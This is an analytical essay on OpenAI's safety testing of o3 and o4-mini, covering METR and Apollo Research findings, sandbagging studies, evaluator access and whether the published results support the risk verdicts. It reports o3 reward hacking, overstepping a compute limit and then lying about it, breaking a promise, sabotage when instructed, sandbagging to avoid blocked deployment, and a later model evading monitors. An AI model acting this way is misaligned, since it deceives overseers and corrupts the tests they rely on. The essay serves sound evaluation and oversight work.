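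o3 could recognise this behaviour as cheating. When METR asked whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Even when the prompt presented the work as scientific research with real consequences, o3 planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one such case among the people who did its tasks, although they too had a financial incentive to score well.

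METR counts successful hacks as failures, so the ones it caught did not raise o3's score. METR warned that it had probably missed some. When it compared its two detection methods on an older Anthropic model, each missed hacks that the other found.

Counting hacks as failures can also make a model look weaker than it is, because it might have done the task honestly if it had not cheated. Suppose that o3's other 19 runs at the graphics-chip task had an average score of m. With five zeros added, the average becomes

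19m ÷ 24 ≈ 0.79m,

which is about a fifth lower. Across all of METR's tasks the effect is much smaller. If 1% of attempts were hacks, recounting every one as a success would raise the overall success rate by at most one percentage point.

A time horizon can change much more, because it depends on a few long tasks. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, at about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded them, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding, so o3's horizon was probably much less sensitive to how cheating was counted.

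### What Apollo Research found

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined both models for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of developers or users. In many of its tests, the prompt gives the model a goal and strongly urges the model to pursue it, and the model then has a chance to deceive someone. o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on tests of scheming, but they still sometimes made false statements to users.

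In one test, the model was limited to 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, then used the tool anyway.

The sandbagging test matters most for the risk determinations. Both models schemed when the prompt gave them a goal, and o3 also schemed without one, which is evidence of how it tends to behave, at least in a situation designed to encourage scheming.

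In its sabotage tests, Apollo explicitly told each model to damage another AI system, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can use later. The results therefore measure only what the models could do, and don't show that o3 would sabotage anything without an instruction. o3 was much better at sabotage than the smaller models, with an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.17 for o4-mini and 0.05 for o3-mini. Apollo considered its results a lower bound, partly because it could not complete every run.

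Both evaluators thought catastrophic harm was unlikely, but Apollo warned that without proper monitoring, a model could cause smaller harms, such as by hiding a mistake and leaving its user with faulty code.

Neither conclusion shows that OpenAI's own test scores were accurate. METR noticed no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI acknowledged that sandbagging might not be visible there. OpenAI wrote that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing a model's internal reasoning.

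### The sandbagging rule

Under the framework, OpenAI could respond to sandbagging either by using an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

OpenAI did not say in the system card that it had applied either response to o3 or o4-mini, and it published no upper bound. The framework may not have required a response, because it does not specify how much sandbagging should trigger one, and Apollo found the behaviour in its own tests, not in OpenAI's.

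OpenAI tested helpful-only models, but a model that doesn't refuse can still underperform on purpose. Helpful-only training may also make deception more common. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 took covert actions in 28.36% of cases, compared with 2.46% for the ordinary version. Apollo did not report a figure for a helpful-only o3, and a model that lies to an auditor will not necessarily hide its knowledge of biology. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat helpful-only testing as a defence against sandbagging.

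A more direct approach is to train a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the test and reward correct answers, so that failing on purpose earns less reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports METR's suggestion that testers might need stronger elicitation of this kind as models approach dangerous levels.

For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's reasoning in some tests. METR checked 789 runs with an automated monitor and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. It thought the models of the time were probably far from able to fake results strategically without being detected. o3 was less capable than GPT-5, so it is even less likely to have done this.

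### Later evidence on o3

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published a larger study of both models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3 took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. The researchers then trained versions of both models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% for o3 and 0.3% for o4-mini.

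Some of that fall may have come from the models recognising the tests. The training made them more aware that they were being evaluated, and this awareness affected their behaviour. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the models' chains of thought, and rarer when they inserted it. Ordinary training to improve capabilities also increased this awareness. The original 13% could therefore understate how often o3 would deceive someone in a realistic situation.

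The rate also depends heavily on what counts as deception. OpenAI gave o3's rate as 8% in the GPT-5 card, and Apollo Research later put it at 5.12% across 24 environments. Apollo had adopted a stricter definition for one coding test, which reduced the rate of covert actions on that test from 57% to 2.1%.

o3's false statements were not limited to artificial tests. In a sample representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI's automated monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses. Some cases were minor, and the monitor made mistakes. When OpenAI gave o3 questions about images and removed the images, the model answered deceptively 87% of the time. Such answers tell a tester little about dangerous capabilities, but they do show that o3's own account of its work was a poor guide to what it had done.

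A March 2026 follow-up by OpenAI examined sandbagging more closely. In one test, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and gave it no other goal. The released model sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% for a checkpoint late in its capabilities training. Over the same period, its rate of misconduct in a test about falsifying logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Training that made o3 more honest in one setting therefore did not stop it from sandbagging in another. METR's clean result for earlier checkpoints may therefore not hold for the released model.

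The same study tracked how often o3 wrote in its chain of thought that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. During capabilities training, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can deliberately underperform on a capability test without mistaking it for an alignment test. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. The capability tests were also difficult engineering tasks, so they do not show how o3 reasoned about biology or hacking.

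Later work suggests that the training gave o3 a stronger reason to score well than to score badly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied checkpoints from an o3 training run before any safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure was

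grader gap = (how often the first copy used the style) − (how often the second copy used it).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority when the two conflict. The gap grew during training. In a separate test, a late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than an early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

These models were not the released o3, but the finding is consistent with o3's reward hacking. A model that pursues whatever the grader rewards will usually try hard on a capability test, because correct answers earn the reward. It might sandbag if it believed that the grader rewarded low scores, or that high scores would have bad consequences, as in the March 2026 test.

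Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to detect deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. o3 was much more open, and METR found that it described its cheating strategies in both its chain of thought and its output. This makes it less plausible that o3 made a large, hidden effort to fail OpenAI's tests.

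### Could this change the verdicts?

The 10.8% rate gives a rough idea of how much occasional sandbagging could matter. If a model deliberately fails a share f of its attempts at random, and s is its measured success rate, its true success rate is

c = s ÷ (1 − f).

With f = 0.108, every score rises by about 12% of its value. o3's 44% on OpenAI's pull requests would become 49%, and its 18% on PaperBench would become about 20%. This correction is probably too large, because the 10.8% comes from a test that gave o3 a reason to fail. It would be too small if o3 had recognised a dangerous-capability test and consistently sandbagged on it.

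Occasional sandbagging cannot explain the cybersecurity results. If o3 had been able to complete the attack on the simulated retailer every time and had sandbagged at this rate, it would have succeeded in about 27 of 30 attempts, but it succeeded in none. Consistent sandbagging is also a poor explanation, because both models completed the attack fairly reliably when they had the solver code. A model trying to hide its hacking ability would have had reason to fail those trials too.

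The conclusion about self-improvement is also fairly secure. Reward hacking would have inflated o3's scores, so correcting for it would move the model further from the High threshold. Reward hacking was also harder in SWE-bench Verified and the pull-request test, because both used hidden tests. When OpenAI gave o3 coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, it responded deceptively 47% of the time, and a habit of falsely claiming success makes a model less useful as a research assistant.

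The PaperBench result is harder to dismiss because sandbagging is another possible reason o3 scored below o1. There is no direct evidence that o3 held back. OpenAI could have looked for some in o3's chain of thought during those runs, but it did not report doing so.

Biology leaves the least room for error, because OpenAI already considered its models "on the cusp" of High. On the tacit knowledge test, any score above about 71% would exceed the expert consensus of 80% after the 12% correction. That would remove one of the main results supporting the verdict, though it would not prove that the model had reached High, since OpenAI never said that the consensus was its threshold. A wrong multiple-choice answer also looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or concealed it.

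The scores could also have been too high. When OpenAI ran ProtocolQA in August, it blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag cheating and manually reviewed every flagged run. The best model it compared, ChatGPT agent with browsing, scored below the median scientist. The helpful-only o3 with browsing had beaten the median scientist in April, so some of its success may have come from answers it found online. That would strengthen the case for the below-High verdict.

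## Did outside evaluators have enough time and access?

METR had 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini. That was probably long enough to notice a dramatic jump in what the models could do autonomously, but too short to find the limits of their abilities. Four other outside organisations tested the models before launch, but OpenAI did not disclose how long any of them had. People had already complained before the launch that testing was rushed, both for outside evaluators and for OpenAI's own staff.

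### The *Financial Times* report

On 11 April 2025, five days before the launch, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" to evaluate new models. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* adds that some testers would have less than a week to evaluate o3 if it launched the following week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the haste reckless.

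The best argument for a long test also comes from GPT-4's evaluation. One person told the newspaper that dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a few days of evaluation would probably have missed them.

The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact because OpenAI also ran automated tests on o3 throughout its training. Testing time also did not fall all at once. OpenAI (2024) reported in the system card for o1-preview, an early version of o1, that outside red-teamers had used successive versions of the model for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. Earlier that year, OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

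The *Financial Times* also reported two complaints about OpenAI's testing, summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One concerned OpenAI's commitment to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by fine-tuning it (training it further), for instance on biological data. Such a check needs specially prepared data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. In the card for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for a newer fine-tuned model. For o3 and o4-mini, the only further training OpenAI described was the kind used to produce a helpful-only model, which removes refusals but does not teach the model more biology.

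The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints rather than the models it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that OpenAI's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it was not "very fair" to describe the testing as reduced.

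Automation helps a lot with tests that a program can grade, such as Capture the Flag challenges. It helps much less when an outside team has to get its own software working with an unfamiliar model, or when a biologist has to read the answers.

### What each evaluator had

The table sets out what OpenAI disclosed in the system card for o3 and o4-mini.

| Evaluator | Subject | Time | Known details of access |
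|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous work | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints of both models; some of OpenAI's internal results, with help in interpreting its own |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Unknown | Fewer runs than planned in some sabotage tests, and no results for some of o3's |
| Pattern Labs | Hacking | Unknown | None specific to Pattern Labs |
| US AI Safety Institute | Hacking and biology | Unknown | Early access |
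| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy | Unknown | Early access, including to an early version of the safeguards |

METR's 15 days are longer than the "less than a week" in press reports, but about a twelfth of six months. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* puts METR's time at three weeks. The two figures would match if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them.

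OpenAI also wrote that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This may not resolve the complaint about checkpoints, because OpenAI wrote in the same card that METR evaluated earlier ones. Both statements can be true if the launch candidates reached METR too late to test, or if only other assessors used them. OpenAI did not say when it supplied the launch candidates.

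The difference between versions can matter. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested a pre-release version of o1 and warned in their joint report that an updated version might give different findings. They called their results preliminary and partial. In OpenAI's own later research, the released o3 sandbagged far more often than a late checkpoint did. Skills may change less than behaviour in the last stage of training, but evaluators can't safely assume that both are "nearly identical" across versions.

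Apollo was missing runs only in its sabotage tests. In its published tests of scheming, it ran each model at least 100 times per evaluation. For sabotage, it planned up to five runs and reported the best score, but in some cases it completed only one. The system card gives "operational constraints" as the reason, which could mean a shortage of time, trouble with access or a technical fault.

Fewer runs lower a best-of-five score, just as fewer attempts lower a pass@k score. A model with a 30% chance of doing well in a single run has about an 83% chance of doing well at least once in five. o3's sabotage score was far above those of the smaller models, and it might have been higher with the full number of runs.

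The government institutes covered the areas where an outside check would have been most useful. Both tested biology, where OpenAI considered its models close to the High threshold. The British institute was also the only outside evaluator that the card lists for chemistry, where OpenAI published no tests of its own. But the card includes no findings from either institute, so readers cannot tell from it whether the government tests supported the verdict, or whether the SAG had the results when it decided.

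### METR's complaint

In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple agent set-ups. A rewritten copy of the article includes a clarification, dated 27 April, that METR did not mean it had less time than it had for o1. Many readers had taken METR's description as confirmation that OpenAI was rushing its testers.

If the clarification is accurate, METR's complaint does not support the claim that testing time was falling. METR apparently had about ten days with o1-preview, so 15 days would have been an increase. The complaint would still show that METR considered the time short for the job. It had the same problem with o1-preview, and wrote after testing that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

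### How short access changes the results

When an evaluator connects a new model to its scaffolding, the first runs often fail because of minor problems, such as the model writing a command in the wrong format, running out of its allotted text or misunderstanding how to submit an answer. The evaluator has to read the failed runs, separate these problems from real inability, fix the set-up and run the tasks again. METR found that a little of this work substantially raised o1-preview's performance, and that many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR ran out of time.

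Suppose that a model succeeds on a share s of tasks, that a share u of its failures are due to the set-up, and that the tester could repair a share r of those with more time. The score would rise to

s + (1 − s) × u × r.

If s = 40%, u = 70% and r = 50%, the score would rise from 40% to 61%. A model that seems comfortably below a threshold could exceed it after a few more weeks of work.

METR's later work suggests that the effect is sometimes much smaller. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model from November 2025, METR said it had checked failed runs by hand and identified seven problematic tasks. Without those tasks, the model's time horizon rose about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by a similar proportion. The same increase would raise o3's horizon from 90 minutes to about 115, which would hardly change anyone's view of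 the model.

Other efforts to improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score raised it little or not at all. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt, but anything beyond five million helped only modestly. OpenAI's own Codex scaffolding seemed to do worse than METR's standard set-up. But by then METR had tested several models of this kind, and its standard set-up had taken much more work to build than a simple agent. METR may have had more room to improve o3's score.

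A short evaluation can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the evaluator has less time to catch cheating. METR's automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's staff read those runs and confirmed that 14 were reward hacks. If METR had counted those 14 as successes, the model's time horizon would have been about 3 hours 48 minutes, an hour longer. That mistake would have distorted the result slightly more than the faulty tasks did, and in the opposite direction.

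The risk in a below-High determination is that evaluators missed a capability, and no realistic extension of testing would remove that risk. After launch, a very large number of people can spend months finding better ways to use a model, and a dozen specialists cannot match them in 15 days or even 50. Evaluators can partly make up for this if they have something later users won't, such as a version that never refuses, permission to fine-tune the model, or the developer's knowledge of how to get the best out of it. The kind of access therefore matters at least as much as the number of days.

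### What the framework promises

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants deeper outside testing of capabilities. If so, it commits to working with third parties, but only "when available and feasible". It makes a similar promise about outside tests of safeguards, mainly for models above High. The SAG may also choose to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. None of these provisions sets a minimum testing time, requires OpenAI to give evaluators the version it will release, or gives them a right to see internal results.

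OpenAI's example of a reason for deeper testing is a result in the Capabilities Report, which its own staff compile. But outside evaluators are most valuable when the company's tests have missed something, and in that case the internal results look harmless and give OpenAI no reason to invite them. A promise of outside testing for every frontier model would fix this, though some of the work would be unnecessary.

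This text did not require OpenAI to bring in any outside organisations for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI judged to be below High. OpenAI brought in five anyway, and some of them tested for deception and autonomy, which are not Tracked Categories.

Besides objecting to the length of its own test, METR wrote that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk, The Decoder reported. According to OpenAI, METR said outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model, and suggested testing during development, testing for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation.

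### Access to later models

OpenAI gave METR wider access for its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. METR could review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether anything in the model's training might make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says both increased METR's confidence in the results. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the wider access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models.

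Outside testing in biology and hacking also changed with later models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside groups in both fields tested GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI reported no such exercise for o3, although its biology verdict depended on the difference between helping experts and helping novices.

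The same post describes a kind of outside check that takes fewer resources. Before releasing gpt-oss, which anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. Few outside groups could have repeated that work, so OpenAI had them review its methods and evidence over several weeks. OpenAI changed the fine-tuning in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. This kind of review would suit cases like o3's biology tests, where much of the uncertainty is about how to interpret the scores.

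More access did not always mean more time. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, about as long as its work on o3, and METR published a log of what happened:

- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint, and a day later a version with visible reasoning.
- On 7 November it received a second checkpoint.
- On 10 November OpenAI answered the most important of METR's written questions.
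- On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected nearly all the results in its final report after the warning about the bug, so its useful testing time was much shorter than the full two weeks. OpenAI published no comparable log for o3, and its figure of 15 days could include similar interruptions.

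OpenAI's written answers made up for some of the lost time. It told METR that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. An evaluator with such answers does not have to discover every good set-up alone. But METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them, so its assessment is less independent than it appears.

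In June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software. OpenAI also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. This was far better access than METR had to o3, but METR still could not obtain a reliable time horizon because the result depended too heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. It instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was below Critical in self-improvement.

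METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, but worried that further training might merely teach models to avoid detection. It wrote that the usual tests before release cannot check this, because checking requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR has since moved towards work with that kind of access. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with it to examine internal incidents, the monitoring of AI agents and the automation of research. Its 11-week study at Anthropic in 2026 was of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol is the latest OpenAI model among METR's listed evaluation reports, which also include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from September 2026.

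Deeper access also carries risks. Evaluators who measure hacking ability often use versions of a model with weakened safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which models exceeded a test's intended limits. It attributed these incidents to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing capabilities. Developers now have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to be careful about who receives versions with weakened safeguards.

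### Who decides what evaluators may publish

An evaluator also needs to be able to report what it finds. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that this review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warned the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

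OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Money is a smaller concern with METR, which accepts free use of the models but no payment for these evaluations. However, even an unpaid assessor may hesitate to criticise OpenAI if it wants early access to the next model.

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors. It did not say whether the agreements for o3 had the same wording. Under the published terms, the outputs of non-public models are confidential, and "non-public" includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released. After a launch, evaluators can publish results from the launched model more freely, but results from an early checkpoint remain confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication, because the checkpoint itself is never released.

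## Do the published results justify the verdicts?

The published results support the verdicts on cybersecurity and self-improvement fairly well, but they are not enough to justify the verdict on biology and chemistry. The biology scores could have come from a model below High or above it, and OpenAI did not explain how it told the difference. It also left out the thresholds it had set for its tests in all three categories.

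### From test scores to a verdict

To show from a single test that a model is below High, OpenAI has to establish four things:

- the model's score, s;
- the score T that would suggest High capability, with a reason to think that a dangerous model would reach it;
- that s is below T;
- that nobody could get a score of T or more from the same model by using it better.

In the system card, OpenAI published the models' scores for most of its tests but never the threshold scores. OpenAI wrote that it compares Capture the Flag results with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but the framework defines High in words and sets no score for any test. It does mention that each automated test has an indicative threshold, so the numbers presumably exist in an internal document.

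OpenAI also did not say whether any score had crossed its indicative threshold, or whether the SAG had asked for a deep dive. The assessments by METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs might qualify, because the framework's examples of deep dives include independent assessments. But OpenAI did not describe them that way, and none of the three covered biology.

The SAG could have reached its biology verdict in two ways, both of which the framework allows. Every score may have been below its indicative threshold. In that case, OpenAI must have set at least one threshold very high, since o3 beat four out of five PhD experts on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, and OpenAI should explain why such a score is not a warning. Alternatively, some scores may have crossed their thresholds and the SAG may have given more weight to other evidence, which OpenAI should then describe. The system card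 does not show which of these happened.

OpenAI committed in the framework to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning internally, so it probably has a written explanation of these verdicts and could have published a summary with little extra work.

The missing thresholds matter less in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, because OpenAI named the results it relied on. The models failed on the simulated networks and scored poorly on open-ended research work, and a reader can see how these results bear on the definition of High without knowing the thresholds. In biology, OpenAI did not say which results showed that the models would give novices too little help to meet that definition.

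### Stein-Perlman's critique

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) similarly complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results, often strong ones, and conclude that a model is safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

On biology, he objected that OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of High, what results would have changed its mind, or how it uses test scores to judge how much a model would help a novice. He thought the results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous capabilities and certainly did not rule them out. He overstated one point when he wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of the four tests. On ProtocolQA, only one version of o3 scored above even the median scientist. This error does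 not undermine his conclusion, because the threshold concerns help to novices.

On cybersecurity, Stein-Perlman pointed out that deep research had solved 70% of the professional Capture the Flag challenges without internet access. That is 11 percentage points more than OpenAI reported for o3 itself in April. OpenAI did not explain the difference or state what score would indicate danger. Stein-Perlman also quoted OpenAI's other, stronger reason, the failures on the simulated networks, but did not argue against it.

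He found similar gaps at the other companies. DeepMind published six multiple-choice results in chemistry and biology for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. Anthropic had also said, when discussing an earlier model, that one biology test was no longer a valid way to rule out danger, but it did not repeat this for Claude 4.

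Anthropic gave the kind of explanation he wanted in one place. It wrote that models without the skill to exploit running programs are unlikely to conduct attacks alone or to help experts much, so failing challenges that test this skill is evidence of safety. OpenAI could have given a similar explanation for each of its biology tests.

Stein-Perlman asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, and that better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

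Readers disagreed about how much the problem mattered. One defended very demanding thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require a model to remember and learn over long periods, so a high score shows little about how useful the model is in practice. The later laboratory trial with novices fits this argument, since models with excellent benchmark scores made no measurable difference to the trial's main result. Another reader asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is. On the EA Forum's copy of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a commenter doubted that any company would volunteer unfavourable findings, but added that outsiders can check many of the claims by testing the public models.

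Stein-Perlman was unsure how much difference better reports would make. He wrote in a comment that he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Publishing the thresholds would not have been enough to justify the verdicts, because OpenAI's scores are lower bounds on what the models can do, and a below-High verdict requires an upper bound. The safety buffer that Stein-Perlman proposed in April 2025 would provide one. If a model scores s, the threshold for High is T, and b is a defensible estimate of how much the score could rise with better methods, then a below-High verdict is justified whenever s + b < T.

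The difficulty is choosing b. In his June critique, Stein-Perlman gave examples of how large it can be. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on some of METR's AI research tasks, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. In a more extreme case, Meta tested its models on a set of cybersecurity problems without letting them reason step by step or use tools. Other researchers allowed both, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

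Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, and a buffer large enough to cover the Meta case would make it impossible to clear any model. A developer could set a more useful buffer by comparing its scores before each past launch with the best scores anyone later got from the same model. The 11-point difference between deep research and o3 suggests how large the buffer might be for OpenAI's hacking challenges, although the two differed in training as well as set-up.

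The number of attempts matters too. On SWE-bench Verified, the helpful-only o3 averaged 71% over four attempts per problem. If the model always solved the same problems, the share it solved at least once would also be 71%. If instead it had the same chance on every problem, the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.71)⁴ ≈ 99%.

OpenAI could have calculated the true figure from the runs it already had. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to count several attempts, because users often get more than one or can easily pick out the best result. He is right when answers are quick to check, as with a program that either runs or crashes, but OpenAI's choice is more realistic for an experiment that takes a month.

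Google DeepMind sets a formal safety margin, an "early warning alert threshold" below the capability level it considers dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed this threshold in cybersecurity, apparently by solving four of the 12 hardest challenges on a new benchmark. DeepMind concluded that a revised model might reach the dangerous level within a few months. Stein-Perlman objected that DeepMind had not published its thresholds either, and he expected Gemini 2.5 Pro to do much better with good scaffolding.

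OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of High in biology was also an early warning, but it gave no number. The statement is hard to reconcile with a safety margin, because if the models were just below T, almost any buffer would have put them above it. The SAG may already have included a buffer, since OpenAI wrote that it takes this uncertainty into account. The models would then have been close to a deliberately cautious line, which would be much more reassuring. OpenAI did not say whether it meant that line or T itself.

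### The promise to test fine-tuned models

Another way to estimate how far a score could rise is to train a copy of the model for the dangerous task and test the copy. OpenAI promised to do this in December 2023, when it wrote in its first framework that it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" without safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). For biology, that would mean a version with extra training in the relevant science. OpenAI explained that such training may draw out more of a model's capability in a category, and that it wanted to test the worst case it knew of.

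In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI tied the testing effort to the access an attacker would have. Its example is fine-tuning a model "if the weights will be released", meaning if anyone will be able to download them. OpenAI did not release the weights of o3 or o4-mini, so version 2 did not clearly call for testing fine-tuned versions of them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Goldman and Kahn. "Quietly" is fair, because OpenAI listed 12 key changes at the end of the new framework and none of them mentions this change. In the entry on elicitation, OpenAI says only that the new version gives more detail. Adler was still happy overall to see the update, and noted that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to make it.

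Adler wrote *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* while the original promise was still in force. He praised OpenAI as the only company to have made the promise, but could not tell from public reports whether OpenAI was keeping it. One commenter, whose team had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled thinking then that the tests would be worse than useless unless companies eventually made fine-tuning an important part of them. Another pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not exist at launch, because people keep building better scaffolding. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions and do not seem to test those either.

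The new rule makes some sense because a person who can only send prompts to o3 cannot retrain it. Tests of a retrained version may therefore overstate what that person could do.

However, the rule assumes that nobody steals the model. A thief could fine-tune it, and the framework requires its strict security controls only for models at High or above. OpenAI would therefore be using a verdict that assumes the weights are secure to decide how much security they need. The SAG could also have used a specialised version's score to get some idea of b.

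The timing weakens OpenAI's position further. It launched the models the day after it published version 2 of the framework, so it must have done nearly all of its testing while the 2023 promise still applied. In the system card, OpenAI reported "custom post-training" and gave the helpful-only model as its example. The phrase could cover other kinds of training, but OpenAI gave no results for a version of either model trained in biology or hacking.

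### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed a lot by the standards of the time. It described 11 tests across the three categories and gave human scores for three of the four biology tests. Stein-Perlman noted in the spring of 2025 that xAI, by contrast, did not yet test its models for dangerous capabilities.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a position paper on disclosures by leading developers, found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and argued that either result alone can mislead. OpenAI avoided this weakness in several tests of o3 and o4-mini by publishing results for helpful-only versions beside those for the launch candidates. Readers could therefore see that the launch candidates' refusals on the long biology questions hid knowledge the models had.

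OpenAI was also open about the limits of its results, warning that its scores were lower bounds, that its confidence intervals could be too narrow and that one biology test was close to saturation. It wrote that its models might soon help novices create biological threats, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to reassure people.

OpenAI's best argument is that the thresholds are missing for good reason. A single pass mark can mislead, because a test may have faults or its answers may be online. OpenAI later had to replace its SWE-Lancer results because of a problem like this. Holistic judgement lets the SAG discount bad results, which it would have to follow if thresholds were binding.

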